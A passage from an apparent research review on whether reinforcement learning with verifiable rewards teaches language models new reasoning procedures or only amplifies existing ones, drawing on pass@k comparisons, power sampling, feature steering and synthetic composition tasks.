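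Since the marking was lenient, this looks like a real improvement in reaching correct answers. It is modest, amounting to 13 more correct answers if the test again had about 120 problems. Slow improvements like this one are easy to miss in a short experiment.

### Arithmetic features that could not be transplanted

Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the arithmetic features hardly affected performance on general-knowledge questions or logic puzzles, so they are not a general mechanism for reasoning.

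The best attempt to strengthen these features in the starting model held them at a fixed strength and added about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. If RL only switched on an existing ability, strengthening the features might be expected to restore most of the gain. During an answer, the trained model kept the features active, whereas in the starting model they gradually faded. Du and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic depends on a process the model must sustain, and that holding the features at a fixed strength can't replace it.

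This failure is compatible with the timing account. Venhoff and colleagues recovered much more by choosing a vector and a strength separately for each steered token, although they used different models and features. But we would also expect the failure if RL had improved the calculations themselves in ways that no fixed vector can imitate. Experiments on larger models don't yet settle the question, because removing features gave inconclusive results at 3B and 7B.

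### Other evidence for reuse

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared RL and SFT more cleanly by training the same base model on the same dataset with each method. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that is trained on the activations of several models at once and learns a separate vector for each feature in each model. A feature is mostly new if its vector is large in the trained model and tiny in the base model. If the vectors are about the same size, the models share the feature.

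Most features were shared after either kind of training. SFT on a teacher's solutions quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes throughout training. This matches the contrast between distillation and RL in the hybrid experiment, and here differences in training data can't explain it.

Shi and colleagues then took questions that only the RL model answered correctly and looked for features that were stronger in that model across all the tasks. Disabling these features made the RL model worse, and amplifying them improved the base model. RL therefore seems to have strengthened something the base model could already use. That may not have been reasoning, because the base model may have failed some of those questions by not finishing or by putting its answer in the wrong place. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) adds another reason for caution, since it links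 the features that RL strengthens to the prompt rather than to the course of the reasoning.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL mostly changes the ranking of tokens to which the base model already gives high probability, at the few points where the next token is uncertain. The researchers then trained base models only at those points, using the models' own rollouts and no RL. On mathematics tests, this matched or beat RL with a tiny fraction of the computing power. If better token choices at a few points can improve a model as much as RL does, the model probably didn't need many new reasoning steps for those tests.

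### Easy and hard problems

How much of RL's gain comes from reasoning steps the model already had seems to depend on how hard the problems are. Du and colleagues compared RL with putting worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After RL, without examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

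The examples provided 97% of RL's gain on the school problems but only 36% on the competition problems. The hybrid shows a similar pattern in the 7B and 32B models, where steering recovered about 90% of the gap on GSM8K and 49 to 60% on the harder tests. The base models evidently had nearly all the steps they needed for school mathematics. A large part of the gain on competition problems remains unexplained. RL might have made the models more reliable at long chains of familiar steps, or taught them something new.

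## Could the base model already solve the same problems?

If RL only makes a model more reliable, the base model should solve the same problems given more attempts. Researchers have tested this by sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem, and in most comparisons the base model catches up with its RL-trained version and often overtakes it. They disagree about what this means, partly because some correct answers are lucky guesses and because a model can lose old solutions during RL while it gains new ones.

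### Estimating pass@k

Sampling exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, since one lucky answer can change the result. Researchers therefore sample a larger number, n, count the correct answers, c, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k answers would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. If two of eight answers are correct and k is 4, then 15 of the 70 possible choices contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Using the observed success rate of 2/8 directly gives 1 − (1 − 2/8)⁴, or about 68%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

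Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 1% of attempts. After RL, the model solves the first problem 60% of the time and the second one never.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The RL model is 30 times as accurate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model is likely to solve both problems.

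### The curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on SimpleRL versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They used six mathematics tests, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested two RL models for code and one for mathematical questions about images. Those three started from models that were already fine-tuned, so they compared each one with the fine-tuned model it started from. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, without worked examples.

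The RL models solved more problems than their base models when given one or a few attempts at each. The base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the stronger RL models started nearly 30 points ahead, but their base models eventually overtook them too. The results for code and images followed the same pattern.

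The RL models also solved almost no problems that the models they started from had not. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the model it started from had solved 19 of those 20.

To check that the base models were not just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that a model could easily guess, they found valid solutions for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the RL model's six. These results are reassuring, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

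Yue and colleagues' perplexity test is weaker evidence. They took two AIME problems and measured how well the base model predicted the RL model's answers. It predicted them about as well as it predicted the more typical of its own answers, and they took this as evidence that the RL model's reasoning was already present in the base model. But perplexity is an average over tokens and can hide a few very improbable choices. If a base model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, but the whole answer becomes more than 10¹⁹ times less probable.

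### Easy questions gain and hard ones can lose

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, followed individual questions through training. They sampled 256 answers to each MATH-500 question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from its RL version. Average accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%.

Most of the improvement came on questions of medium difficulty. The base model answered 78 questions correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, and the RL model answered 65 of these questions correctly in more than 128 attempts. The base model answered another 18 questions correctly only one to four times. After RL, eleven of them stayed in that range, three fell to zero and four improved.

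Kim and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO works. A very hard question usually gives no training signal, but updates from easier questions in the same batch change weights that the model also uses for the hard one. These updates can make a rare solution to the hard question even rarer.

They also found a result that doesn't fit the simplest version of sharpening. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while fine-tuning it on the RL model's answers raised it to 74.2%, close to the RL model's 74.8% in the same experiment. The RL model's answers were not noticeably longer and contained fewer words such as "wait", so it wasn't obvious what made them better training examples.

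Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that the base model's correct answers differ in quality from the RL-trained model's, a difference that pass@k can't detect. They also conclude that RL produced good answers that were absent from the base model's output, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. They used up to eight correct answers per question from the base model without choosing the best-reasoned ones, so similar answers could have been present but rare.

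### Does distillation do more?

Distillation gave a different result from RL in Yue and colleagues' tests. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved a much larger share of the problems than the base model at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns from its teacher, whereas RL keeps it within the base model's limits.

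A teacher model's answers contain facts and methods as well as a style of reasoning, and Kim and colleagues tried to separate the style from the facts and methods. They used the 1.5B version of DeepSeek's distilled model, which had trained on about 800,000 answers, and made a second model by fine-tuning the same base model on answers from QwQ-32B. They trained the second model only on questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, so the answers should have contained little new knowledge.

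DeepSeek's model reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts. The second model improved on single attempts, from 60% to 68% on MATH-500, but the base model caught up with it at large k, as it does with RL models. The second model also failed every attempt at seven of the 18 hard questions that the base model had solved one to four times.

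Kim and colleagues infer that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds knowledge. Their experiment makes that plausible, but the two models also differed in the amount of training, and the second was trained on at most 30,000 answers. Nobody measured which facts DeepSeek's answers had added. The gap on AIME 2025 is also only four problems.

### Imitating RL without training

If RL only sharpens a model, a different way of sampling from the base model should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It aims to draw each complete answer with a probability proportional to

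p(answer)^α

where p is the base model's probability and α is 4 in their main experiments. An answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no reward or answer key, so it helps only if the answers that the model finds probable also tend to be right.

A common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, raises the probability of each next token to a power instead. Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can favor different answers. Suppose a model starts with method A 40% of the time and always continues the same way. It starts with method B 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete B answer has a probability of 30%. With an exponent of α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks A 16% of the time because B is the likelier first step. Power sampling picks A 61% of the time because the A answer is the likeliest complete answer.

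Calculating the probabilities of all possible answers is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes a block of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps one of the two versions, using a rule that favours the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It repeats the rewriting and selection ten times per block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

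| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling from the base model achieved 87% of the gain from GRPO. Lowering the base model's temperature alone achieved 67%. This means much of RL's apparent gain came from comparing it with a base model sampled too randomly. Power sampling also produced more varied answers than GRPO, and its pass@k on MATH-500 was higher for every k above 1.

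Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a faster version that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting from random points wastes most of the computation, so its method rewrites mainly around the uncertain tokens.

Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling or greedy decoding. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain from RL across three pairs of models. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues already used a fairly low temperature for ordinary sampling. When Karan and Du's result is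 measured from the low-temperature score in the table above, power sampling recovers 61% of the remaining gain from GRPO, not 87%. The newer experiments also used other models and allowed much longer answers. On AIME, power sampling left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a hybrid of Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL version. It samples from the base model but takes the RL model's choice where the two disagree on the next token, whereas Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid steered the base model. Only about 4% of tokens came from the RL model, yet the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL on 120 AIME problems. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The RL model's choices therefore depend on the problem in ways that general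 sharpening and simple rules do not reproduce.

The hybrid also did well with many attempts:

| 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the RL model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid beat the RL model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar but less certain, with an interval that just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created new reasoning. It does suggest that an RL model can contain useful choices that its pass@256 score doesn't show, because its answers have also become less varied.

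### Right answers for the wrong reasons

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model can do better by narrowing the range, without solving the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT is short for "chain of thought"). It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c counts only correct answers with correct reasoning.

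They applied CoT-Pass@K to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the pairs in Yue and colleagues' study. An 8B reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers tried three rules for combining its verdicts, from accepting a solution if any verdict was favourable to accepting it only if all were. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the RL model. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and a set of easier competition problems, which the base model could already solve properly, and the RL model showed no gain on Minerva Math.

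This is a serious objection to using ordinary pass@k on AIME. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' manual checks, which found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined, but those checks covered far fewer solutions and a smaller model. The automated judge can also make mistakes. It may reject a base model's solution because it skips steps, although Wen and colleagues read a number of the disputed cases and agreed with the judge.

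Code offers a cleaner test because a program rarely passes a good set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that the RL model AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a higher pass@k than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. A second RL model, Skywork-OR1, also kept a lead, which came entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found no lasting lead in code, so the answer probably depends on the training recipe and the starting model. Both RL models that Wen and colleagues tested on code started from a distilled reasoning model, which could have found more useful solutions to learn from than an ordinary base model.

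In their 2025 preprint of the same paper, Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts have sound reasoning and the rest have flawed reasoning. Suppose also that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, and under GRPO, sound rollouts get an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36. Training favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, but a flawed rollout that happens to reach the right answer still gets a positive advantage. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. This argument explains why reasoning improves, but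 it doesn't show whether the base model could have produced the same reasoning with more attempts.

### What longer training loses

A change in pass@k reflects both the problems a model has learned to solve and those it can no longer solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary RL is almost certain to lower pass@k when k is large. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its success rate is probably already high enough to make pass@256 almost 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It also concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it worse at other problems.

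They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yue and colleagues' detailed figures show the same timing. In the first 150 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Another 300 steps added 3.2 points to pass@1 and took 4.4 points off pass@256. On MATH-500, short training runs with six RL algorithms all ended with pass@256 slightly above the base model's. The loss of coverage therefore depends on how long training lasts and which problems the test contains. Less random output explains only part of the loss, because raising the RL model's temperature to restore variety did not close the gap.

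To check whether the falling total hid new solutions, Chen and colleagues tracked 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two training passes, the RL model solved 70 of them at least once. By the end of training, it solved 38, and it failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Many of the 70 problems may not reflect new abilities. A model with an unchanged, very low success rate can fail 256 times and then succeed at least once in the next 256 attempts. If the two batches contain one success in total, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the second. If they contain five, the chance that all five fall in the second is about 3%. Only three of the 70 problems had five or more correct answers after RL, and with so many problems, a few such cases could occur by chance. The evidence for losses is stronger, since 32 of the lost problems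 had at least five correct answers before RL.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which makes the sampled mistakes less probable. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests. Making common mistakes less probable also makes rare existing solutions easier to find, so the gain may not reflect new reasoning. The base model could probably already solve many of the training problems, because a model with a 5% success rate gets all eight rollouts wrong 66% of the time.

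From this they developed a method that gives most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those with at least four successes in eight attempts. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a basic RL method that trains on all the problems.

| Test | Pass@1, base → new method | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 → 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
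| OlympiadBench | 28.5 → 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva Math | 24.4 → 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

These results come from one 7B model and one training run per method, but they show that RL can raise accuracy without reducing coverage. They are much weaker evidence that RL extends coverage, because the only sizeable gain over the base model is on AIME 2025, where the 10-point difference amounts to three problems.

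### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k assumes there is a way to recognise a correct answer when it appears. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5B base model answered 97.2% of MATH-500 questions correctly at least once in 256 attempts, but its most common answer was correct for only 72.0%. For about a quarter of the questions, the model produced a correct answer that choosing the most common one would have missed.

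The RL model was right 74.2% of the time with a single attempt, slightly more often than a vote among 256 answers from the base model. That is a large practical improvement, even though the two models had almost the same pass@256.

The base model's rare successes are more useful when its answers can be checked. A solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts takes an average of 1,000 attempts to find. If a programming task comes with good tests, a computer can run them on every attempt and keep one that passes, so sampling the base model many times can replace some of what RL provides. Without such a check, a user who gets 1,000 different answers cannot tell which one to believe.

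## When does RL build a procedure the base model could not reach?

Sampling a public base model thousands of times can show that it rarely solves a problem, but not what it learned in pretraining. Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what text the model saw, so a method that appears after RL could be new or could have been in that text. Researchers have therefore created tasks with made-up rules, and in some cases trained small models from scratch only on those tasks. In several of these experiments, RL taught a model to combine simple steps into procedures it had almost never produced before. In others it did not, and the main difference seems to be whether the model came across some complete solutions during training.

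### A language of rewriting rules

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters. A fixed grammar lists the longer strings that each of 20 letters can expand into. If the grammar contains a → bc, the model may expand a into bc or contract bc back into a. No two letters share a longer string, so each contraction has only one correct result. In pretraining, the model saw long chains of random expansions and contractions, applied one rule at a time with no goal.

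For RL, the researchers started with a single letter, expanded it several times and gave the model the resulting string. The model had to contract the string back to the original letter and write out each step, using at most 256 tokens. It received a reward of 1 if its steps had the right layout, each step began where the last one ended and the final letter was correct. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar.

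The token limit determines how hard a problem is. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit. At level 2 that solution is one step too long, at level 3 it is two steps too long, and so on, so from level 2 up the model needs a shortcut. One kind of shortcut, a macro contraction, combines successive steps. Contracting bae normally takes two steps (ae → c, then bc → a), but a macro contraction writes bae → a in one. The other kind, a parallel contraction, applies two independent rules at once. A program given the grammar can recognise both kinds and label any other shortcut as invalid.

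The base model seldom solved the harder problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each:

| Level | Steps over the limit | Solved by the base model in 64 attempts | In 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Each level had 16 test problems, so one problem is 6.25% of a level. After RL on levels 1 to 3 only, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base model had failed all 1,024 attempts on each of the 32 problems at those two levels, which puts its average success rate below about one in 11,000, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed only about 0.15% of the time.

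The base model had a few successes at levels 2 and 3, where no solution that uses one rule at a time fits within the limit, so it must already have taken an occasional shortcut, valid or not. RL therefore had something to reinforce at the levels it trained on, and the model then used what it had learned on harder problems.

### How the shortcuts developed

Early in RL, most successful solutions still used one rule at a time. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary ones by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions became common later. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts it had built up and no longer depended on finding one by chance each time.

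During training, the program sampled only from the model's five most probable tokens at each point, so every token in a new shortcut was already among the current model's top five. The base model had almost no chance of choosing enough of the right tokens in a row. RL made complete solutions reachable through many small changes, each of which depended on something the model could already sample.

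Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model with RFT on the same kinds of problems. It improved faster than the RL model at first but then levelled off, and it fell furthest behind on the hardest levels. The RFT model tried plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. The researchers explain the difference by adding up the GRPO advantages of all the rollouts that contain a particular pattern. If n of G rollouts are correct, and the pattern appears in k⁺ correct rollouts and k⁻ wrong ones, the total is

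√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

GRPO therefore reinforces a pattern only if it is more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of those two and in four of the six wrong ones. The advantages of the rollouts containing the shortcut sum to 3.46 × (1/2 − 4/6), or about −0.58, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. RFT trains only on the correct rollouts, so it teaches the model to imitate the shortcut along with the rest of the correct solution.

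With unlimited samples and very small updates, this difference would disappear at first, because making correct answers more probable makes all other answers less probable. That helps explain why RFT starts so well. But the experiment used only four rollouts per problem, so RFT kept copying errors that happened to appear in successful solutions.

### What pretraining had to supply

Knowing the rules was not enough for the base model to develop shortcuts reliably during RL. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. When three expansions and one contraction are possible, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a 25% chance and a weight of 4 gives it a 57% chance. Models pretrained with low weights never reliably developed shortcuts during RL, while higher weights led to earlier and more frequent shortcuts.

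A higher weight produces more contractions and also more contractions in a row. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a dataset with about as many contractions as the data with a weight of 2, but fewer consecutive ones. A model pretrained on this dataset behaved much like one pretrained on data with a weight of 1. The model apparently had to see consecutive contractions before it could learn to compress a sequence of steps.

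### The same test on a larger model

The shortcuts in the grammar are fixed strings, so the small model could have memorised them one by one. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of operations such as AND and OR with meaningless tokens, then used SFT to teach the model what each token did and how to remove one operation at a time. They then trained the model using GRPO with a 128-token limit.

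Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that needed no shortcut, but it rarely solved the harder ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut and had no invalid steps.

The researchers then counted how often the model correctly used each shortcut on test circuits where that shortcut applied. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so "Y XOR Y" is always false and "Y XOR NOT Y" is always true.

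| Shortcut | Needed during RL? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed with every circuit, so the model had learned operations rather than fixed strings. It also applied them to a closely related case that training had not required. It never used the shortcut in the last row, which works on a different principle, so the transfer was narrow.

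These simplifications almost certainly appeared in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data under their ordinary names, so RL may have helped the model connect the new tokens to rules it had already learned. The last row is slight evidence against this, because the model didn't use that rule even though it is in most logic textbooks.

A more general limitation is that the problems are hard mainly because of the token limit. With more tokens, the starting models could have solved many of them one step at a time. RL taught the models a shorter procedure, which made them more capable under the limit, but this differs from learning to solve a problem that no number of familiar steps would solve.

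### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes vowels and another reverses the string, so applying both in that order turns "planet" into "plnt" and then "tnlp".

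Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time through RFT. The definitions were available only while it generated the training answers, and after that it had only the function names. The researchers then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other, which it had learned only individually.

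| Second stage of training | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | – | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on combinations of four functions from about 1% to 15%. On five-function problems, a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs scored about 4 percentage points higher than the starting model with one attempt and about 25 points higher with 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of learning is hard to see in tests made up mostly of problems the base model can already solve.

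RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Before RL, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for example by applying just one function. After RL on pairs, that mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

The skill also helped with Countdown, the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' study. RL on string problems raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only for a model that had already learned basic Countdown. RL on single string functions raised it to about 20%.

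These results are strong evidence that RL taught the model to handle combinations, but weaker evidence that the ability was new. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that a large pretrained model may already have learned patterns for combining operations. Llama had surely seen a lot of code with nested functions. The first training stage, fine-tuning on about 116,000 examples of single functions, may also have taught the model to stop after one function. In that case, RL partly restored a behavior that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

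Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to handle longer problems. Going from two functions to five tests both abilities at once, so the improvement on unseen pairs is clearer evidence that the model learned to combine skills. The improvement on longer chains also shows that the model could keep combining them over more steps.

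### When separate skills were not enough

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion using generated mathematics problems. They trained Qwen models by RL on skills separately, then tested whether the models could combine them. One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

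The models improved substantially on harder versions of the problems they had trained on, but only a little on combined problems. When a problem required an entirely different approach, they improved little or not at all. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training never rewarded combining skills. Their own model also failed when they trained it only on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

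The kind of combination probably matters too. In the string task, the model can finish one function and pass the result to the next. Sun and colleagues chose problems where running two known methods one after the other is not enough. In the polynomial example, the model has to notice that an idea about whole numbers also applies to polynomials.

In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), RL rewarded solving combined problems but still failed in one condition. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where totals wrap around after 10 and arbitrary symbols replace the digits. In some problems the model must compute the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. After SFT on these separate problems, RL on chains of three to five of them, where each part needs the previous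 answer, did not improve accuracy. When the SFT data also included two-part chains, the same RL produced large gains.

Another of their experiments shows how much RL can depend on the methods in the SFT data. SFT taught one model only to work forwards through the operations and another only to work backwards from the result. A third model's SFT examples used both methods at random. All three were then trained with RL on longer problems.

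| Methods in the SFT data | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods learned which one suited each type of problem, as the timing account would predict. The backwards-only model's accuracy at finding the starting number rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but its accuracy on problems that were easier to solve forwards stayed at about 12%. RL did not lead it to the simpler method of reading the operations in order.

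### The edge of competence

The difficulty of the RL problems may explain much of this disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic story problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

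On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which problems it trained on. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence. It contains problems that the model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. They recommend choosing RL problems from this range and repeating the selection as the model improves, because problems that were once too hard will move into it.

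This could explain the failed chains in *Select and Improve*. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 20% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It then solves 20% of two-part chains, 4% of three-part chains and 0.16% of five-part chains. A group of eight rollouts has an 83% chance of containing a correct solution to a two-part chain, but a 28% chance for three parts and about a 1% chance for five. Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-part chains, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts.

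Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a model must know about a subject before RL can help. They pretrained models on stories in one setting with up to 20 operations, and varied the share of simple two-operation problems from a second setting. They then used RL to train the models equally on both settings. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

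The 1% threshold comes from one size of model and one kind of problem, so it is not a general constant, and 1% of 10 billion tokens would still be 100 million tokens. The models had already learned to solve long problems in the first setting, so this experiment tests whether they can apply a known procedure to new material. It does show that RL can build on a modest amount of basic knowledge.

### Do the results conflict?

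Qu offers a way to compare these experiments by asking two questions about a model before RL. Can it produce complete solutions in a realistic number of attempts, and can it carry out each of the necessary steps when someone tells it which step to take? The answers define three regimes:

- In the amplification regime, the model can do both, and RL makes its successes more frequent.
- In the composition-limited regime, it can carry out the steps but rarely puts them together. RL may help if the model occasionally succeeds. Otherwise it needs examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress.
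- In the acquisition-limited regime, it can't carry out at least one of the steps and probably needs new training data first.

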